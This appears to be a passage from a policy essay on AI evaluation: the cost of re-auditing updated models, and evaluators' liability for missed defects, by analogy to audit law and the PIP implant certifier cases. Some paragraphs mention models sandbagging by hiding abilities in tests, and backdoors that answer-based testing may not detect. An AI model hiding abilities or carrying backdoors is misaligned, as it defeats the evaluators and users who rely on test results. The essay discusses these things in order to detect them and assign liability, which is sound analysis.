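The dated change log in OpenAI's system card for Astra shows how quickly such a document can change. OpenAI published the card on 3 September 2026. On 9 September it added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". On 22 September it corrected some health results from misconfigured tests and added two more models. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Someone still relying on the original card at that point, less than four weeks after publication, would have had some wrong figures and no information about dots.

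### The cost of testing every update

Rerunning a test can be cheap. At the median price, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 attempts on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. But according to Engadget, the UK AI Security Institute spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it. Two models now succeed every time, so evaluators can no longer use the network to tell whether the next model is better. Evaluators can make tests cheaper to run, for instance with a tool from the institute that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, but they can't reduce the work of inventing new tests this way.

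Full evaluations also take up much of a model's useful life. The UNIAN news report *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, from Ukraine, dates the public release of GPT-6.2 Astra to two weeks before the Zero Energy result, or about 11 weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. An outside evaluation of 20 business days would take four of those 11 weeks.

Auditing every smaller update would be less practical. If a developer updated its model every two weeks, auditing all 26 versions would cost $7.8 million a year at $300,000 each, the lowest price Brundage and colleagues estimate for a limited audit. The largest companies could afford that, but an audit takes at least a few weeks, so each one would finish after the next version had come out.

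The developer could instead pay for one full audit a year and a $10,000 check of each of the other 25 versions, for a total of $550,000. Whether that is good enough depends on how many dangerous updates the cheap check misses. If one update in 50 makes the model materially more dangerous, that will happen about once every two years. A check that catches 80% of these updates would miss one about every ten years, and one that catches 40% would miss one about every three. The developer should measure the check's detection rate before relying on it, for example by running it on versions with planted defects.

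Developers could also release fewer updates. If this developer combined its changes into four releases a year, a full audit of each would cost $1.2 million, and customers would know for three months at a time that they were using the version the auditors had examined. Urgent security fixes could not wait that long, but they would suit a plan like the FDA's, because the developer can say in advance what a fix may change and which tests it must pass.

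None of this protects a certificate from changes outside the system it covers. After the Zero Energy result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Even if an organisation has changed nothing on its network since then, the attackers it has to withstand have become more capable.

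## Who answers for a defect the evaluation missed

A certificate can be up to date and cover the right version of a model, yet still be wrong. If the model hurts someone, a court may have to decide whether the evaluators should have found the defect, and who pays if they could not have. Courts have little experience with these claims against AI evaluators, but they have long decided similar claims about houses, company accounts and medical devices.

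### What a buyer should have noticed

In English-speaking countries, house buyers have traditionally had to look for defects themselves. A buyer who misses a patent defect, one that a reasonable inspection would reveal, usually has no claim unless the seller hid it. English-style common law gives no automatic claim for a latent defect either, so careful buyers ask for a written guarantee. Quebec automatically protects buyers against latent defects unless the parties agree to a sale without guarantee. A seller who knew about the defect, or took care not to find out, is in a much weaker position.

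The fact that a defect was latent may excuse the person who inspected the house, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss. In *Dermott v. Jones* (1864), a latent weakness in the soil had made a building dangerous. The US Supreme Court held that the builder bore the cost because he had promised a building fit for use.

An evaluator who promises to test a model carefully has kept that promise even if the testing misses a defect, but one who promises that the model is safe has taken on the builder's risk. A customer may easily read "We ran these tests and found nothing" as a promise that the model is safe, when it is only a promise that the tests were done carefully.

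### The watchdog and the bloodhound

Financial auditors promise to do their work carefully. In *Re Kingston Cotton Mill* (1896), the manager of an English cotton company had overstated its inventory for years, and the company had paid dividends it could not afford. The auditors had taken the inventory figures from certificates the manager signed.

The auditors could have caught the manager with simple arithmetic. Suppose a mill starts the year with 100 tonnes of cotton, buys 500 and uses or sells 550. It should have 50 tonnes left, so a certificate for 200 needs explaining. The Court of Appeal accepted that a comparison like this would have given the auditors reason to ask questions, but held that they didn't have to make it. They could trust a manager of good reputation as long as nothing made them suspicious. Lord Justice Lopes called the auditor "a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound", though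 he added that an auditor who does find something suspicious should investigate it fully.

What counts as reasonable care has changed since then. In 1938 investigators discovered that the accounts of McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, included about $10 million of stock that did not exist. The American profession responded by requiring auditors to observe stock counts. An auditor who accepted a manager's word for a large stock, as the Kingston auditors did, would probably be careless today.

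International Standard on Auditing 240 sets out auditors' duties on fraud. Its current revision, published in 2025, applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. Auditors must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or error. The standard states that auditors are more likely to miss fraud than error, because people who commit fraud forge documents and conspire, and more likely still when managers are responsible. But the revision specifies that this does not reduce the duty to look for fraud. It also requires auditors of publicly traded companies to report on the most significant fraud-related matters they dealt with.

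Many people expect an audit to catch any large fraud. Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between this belief and the auditor's actual duty. In 2019 the professional body ACCA divided the gap into what the public misunderstands, what auditors fail to do, and what the public reasonably wants but the rules don't yet require.

AI evaluation has the same gap, and each part of it needs a different remedy. A clearer report would help a buyer who thinks a clean result on a cyber test means a model can't help hackers. An evaluator that skipped a test it had promised to run should do better work. If the public wants evaluators to catch a developer that deliberately hides a model, evaluators would need more access and a duty to use it, not just clearer reports and better work.

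### Eight visits by appointment

A major modern test of a certifier's duty is the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that sold silicone breast implants worldwide. EU law required PIP to have an outside certifier, known as a notified body, and in 1997 it hired the German company TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system. After the EU moved breast implants into the highest risk class in 2003, TÜV Rheinland also approved their design.

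The approved design used medical gel from an American supplier, Nusil, but PIP secretly replaced much of it with cheap industrial silicone. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, PIP filled some implants with one gel and some with the other, at random. A woman could find out which gel she had only by having her implants removed.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Before each visit, PIP switched production back to the approved gel and hid every trace of the unapproved one, according to *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020* (2020), a judgment of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court.

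French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Courts later convicted its managers of fraud. Because PIP could not pay, the women sued its insurer, their surgeons and clinics, public health agencies, and TÜV Rheinland.

TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) sets out the certifier's defence that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished implants, and that PIP had deceived it along with everyone else. The criminal courts did find that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud, but it could still have been careless in failing to notice it.

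### A duty to be alert

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud. The Bundesgerichtshof asked the EU's highest court what the medical-device directive then in force required certifiers to do.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, though it had the power to do so. It did have a duty to be alert, and once it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all necessary steps.

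This is close to the rule in *Kingston Cotton Mill*, and Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out its weakness. If a certifier only has to act when it has evidence, and doesn't have to make the visits most likely to produce that evidence, it is hard to see how it would learn of a fraud except from public sources. They add that certification is not designed to detect fraud and works largely because most companies are willing to follow the rules.

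The Court of Justice also held that certifiers' work is meant to protect patients. But the directive gave patients no right to compensation from a careless certifier, so each country's own law had to decide. The results varied widely:

| Date | Court | Decision on TÜV Rheinland |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | Liable; interim payments of about €3,000 per claimant |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Not liable |
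| June 2017 | Bundesgerichtshof | Not liable to Schmitt, who had shown no breach of duty |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | The 2015 decision quashed and the case sent to Paris |
| February 2020 | Bundesgerichtshof | Liability to patients possible in principle; a health insurer's claim sent back to Nuremberg |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | Liable in a second, larger case |
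| May 2023 | Cour de cassation | Breach of duty confirmed in the second case; compensation sent to Lyon for a new decision |

### Twenty thousand implants and no gel

The German and French courts considered different evidence. In Schmitt's case, the Bundesgerichtshof told the Court of Justice that TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) relies on a fuller account from the criminal investigation. Auditors checked PIP's purchasing department during visits between November 2004 and February 2009, and they told investigators that checking the raw material supply was one of the first steps in such an audit.

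In 2004 PIP bought no Nusil, the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. It deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its computer records but did not invent purchases of the approved one. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to cover the shortfall, but the criminal investigation's finding seems more reliable on this point.

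The Cour de cassation upheld the conclusion that this was an obvious anomaly and that it justified a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because staff hid the industrial gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

TÜV Rheinland had argued that the comparison was much harder than it sounded, because auditors would have had to match PIP's purchases of many materials for many products, its stocks and any cancelled orders at every visit. The certifier also said that until late 2009 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other companies', at a rate of around 0.04%. These points are fair for a small shortfall, but much weaker when a factory has bought none of its main ingredient for a year.

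The Kingston auditors were not held liable for failing to make the same kind of comparison, but a modern certifier of a surgical implant was. AI auditors could face a similar question of liability if they received a developer's computing records and never compared them with its declared training runs.

The French judgment also shows that a defect can become discoverable without changing. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001 to March 2010. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory, because PIP's fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the missing gel at their visit of 24–26 November 2004. A woman who received an implant in 2003 may therefore have had a weaker claim against the certifier than one who received hers in 2005, even if both implants contained the same industrial gel.

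French courts have continued to hold the certifier to this duty. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) cites two further rulings by the Cour de cassation, both from 2024. The Spanish news agency EFE reports that in January 2026 the Toulon court ordered final compensation of between €6,000 and €47,000 each for 371 women. That was almost 16 years after inspectors found the gel.

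### Visits without an appointment

While the court cases were still under way, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) gave notified bodies non-binding advice to make unannounced visits. It also advised them to compare the quantity of approved raw material with the number of finished products where a manufacturer might swap materials.

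The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, turned much of it into law. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits at random times, at least once every five years, and test samples of the devices. For the highest-risk devices, they must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of material match the number of finished products.

A surprise visit every five years gives little protection by itself. The criminal investigation found that PIP cheated for seven and a half years, so it would have faced at least one visit. But if visits came exactly five years apart, half of the frauds that lasted two and a half years might escape one. The checks on quantities probably protect better, because auditors can make them from several years of records and a company can't prepare for them by cleaning the factory at the last minute.

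AI evaluators could test the public product from an ordinary customer account without telling the developer. This would show whether customers get the model that the evaluators approved, but it would not reveal anything about models that only the developer's staff can use.

### When nobody could have found the defect

These cases were about careless inspectors, but under the EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), manufacturers can be liable without being careless. The directive applies to products, including software and AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm. Claims can cover death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not property used only for work or data used even partly for work. A business that merely lost money because of a model's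 bad advice can't claim under the directive.

Under the development-risk defence, manufacturers escape liability if they prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may exclude this defence for some products.

The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the manufacturer knew or what its competitors usually did. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case about the previous directive, the court's adviser said a European manufacturer could not reasonably be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a regional journal in Manchuria. AI developers will rarely have that excuse, since researchers usually publish new ways of testing models online, in English.

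Under the new directive, the defence also depends on the state of knowledge after the product went on the market, for as long as it remained within the manufacturer's control, which can include control through software updates. Suppose a developer releases Model X in January 2027 with a defect that no known test can find. In June, researchers publish a test that finds it, and in September the defect injures a patient. If the developer was still updating the model, it would probably struggle to use the defence.

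Manufacturers may also lose the defence if they knew that such defects existed but could not tell which products had them. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court heard claims from patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For part of the period at issue, the risk was known but no screening test could identify the infected blood. The judge held that the defence did not cover a known risk, even if nobody could find the defect in a particular bag of blood.

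If EU courts took the same view of AI, developers could rarely use the defence for jailbreaks or invented facts, because these faults are well known even when nobody could have predicted the exact prompt that caused an injury. A developer could reply that people have warned that models might do almost anything, so this reading would leave the defence with little use. Courts will have to decide how specific a warning must be before it counts as knowledge of a defect.

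### How a published test changes the answer

Each published method makes more defects discoverable. In 2025 Taylor and colleagues showed that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer could restore its performance. If a model later caused harm through an ability it had hidden in tests, and this training would have revealed that ability, the developer would find it difficult to argue that nobody could have discovered it.

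The answer is less clear when a method works only some of the time. Suppose a published test finds a defect in 20% of attempts. If the attempts were independent, running it 20 times would find the defect almost 99% of the time. A court applying the directive might well conclude that the defect could be discovered. But an outside evaluator who only had time to run the test twice might still have taken reasonable care.

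A developer can run tests that require the model's weights, but an evaluator who can only send prompts cannot. The same defect may therefore be discoverable for the developer and latent for the evaluator, which gives evaluators a practical reason to record what access they asked for and what the developer refused.

Some backdoors may be undetectable by any efficient test of a model's answers. A developer that unknowingly released a model with one would have a better argument for the defence, but would still have to show that training records or other evidence could not have revealed it. A clean test report would not be enough on its own, because the defence depends on the whole state of knowledge.

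The defence may also discourage a developer from publishing a better test, because publication makes it harder for the developer and its competitors to claim later that a defect was undiscoverable. Keeping the test secret would not help the developer much, since it could hardly prove that nobody could find a defect it had found with that test. But secrecy might help competitors, which is a good reason for public institutes to develop and publish tests.

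### What AI rules and contracts say about evaluators

The directive covers manufacturers, importers and some others in the supply chain, but not independent evaluators as such. Someone seeking compensation from an evaluator would usually have to show carelessness under national law, as the women did with TÜV Rheinland. The Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

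The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless the state takes on their liability or does the assessments itself. The medical-device directive contained almost the same rule, and the Court of Justice held in *Schmitt* that it did not give patients a right to compensation. The AI Act's rule will probably not create such a right either, although the insurance makes it more likely that a certifier can pay.

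Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the outside evaluators to whom they give access after release, as long as those evaluators follow certain rules. This protects an evaluator whose findings embarrass a developer, but it does not stop an injured customer from suing the evaluator.

American rules are less extensive. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have prohibited auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in their reports. The prohibition would not have covered careless work. Illinois's audit law does not appear to settle whether an injured person can sue the auditor.

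Evaluators and developers seldom publish their contracts. Their announcements about the embedded evaluators of 2026 mostly cover access, redactions and payment. A contract could cap the evaluator's liability to the developer, or require the developer to cover claims that third parties bring against the evaluator. It normally can't take away a third party's right to sue, because the third party never agreed to it.

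Liability may also depend on the purpose of the report. In its 2020 judgment, the Bundesgerichtshof held that patients could not rely on the contract between PIP and TÜV Rheinland, because PIP had wanted certification to enter the market. The judges contrasted this with expert reports that a client commissions to show to other people. An AI developer that hires an evaluator and advertises the favourable conclusion looks more like the second kind of client, so under German law a customer who relied on that conclusion might have a better contractual argument than the patients did.

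### Should evaluators have to pay?

The PIP case offers a strong argument for liability, because the manufacturer had collapsed and the certifier was one of the few parties left that could pay. Liability also gives evaluators a reason to be thorough when the developer chooses them and would prefer a quick, clean report. If evaluators need insurance, insurers may refuse to cover those with poor methods, which would put some pressure on them to improve even where no regulator does.

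But an evaluator's liability could far exceed its fee. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 for a limited audit and has a one in 1,000 chance of missing a defect that leads to a $1 billion judgment against it. Its expected loss is $1 million, more than three times the fee. A nonprofit that takes no payment for its assessments would have even less reason to accept that risk.

Evaluators who feared being held responsible for a missed defect might do less testing, or write reports so cautious that nobody could use them. They might also avoid the most dangerous models, where evaluation matters most. And judges would be ruling after a disaster, when one missed clue among thousands of transcripts would seem much more obvious than it had at the time.

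A cap on the evaluator's liability would address much of this. In the example, a $10 million cap would reduce the expected loss to $10,000. Germany already caps an auditor's liability for ordinary carelessness at €16 million for an audit of a listed company, with no cap for gross negligence. But victims of a large disaster would recover only a small part of their losses if the developer could not pay, so a cap makes sense only if developers must carry much larger insurance.

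The fairest rule is probably to make evaluators liable, up to a cap, for careless work within their stated scope, and to remove the cap if they lied or ignored obvious evidence. An evaluator who missed a hidden backdoor in a four-week test through an API would owe nothing if the test was competent. An evaluator who saw that the developer had supplied the wrong model and signed anyway would have ignored obvious evidence, much like an auditor who saw 20,000 implants and no gel.

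Lawmakers should be careful about combining such a rule with protection for certified developers, as California's SB 813 would have done. If certification gives the developer a defence against an injury claim and the certifier has taken reasonable care, a person injured by a latent defect may have nobody to claim from. A certificate that reduces the developer's liability should therefore come with a guarantee, an insurance policy or a public fund that pays when nobody was at fault.
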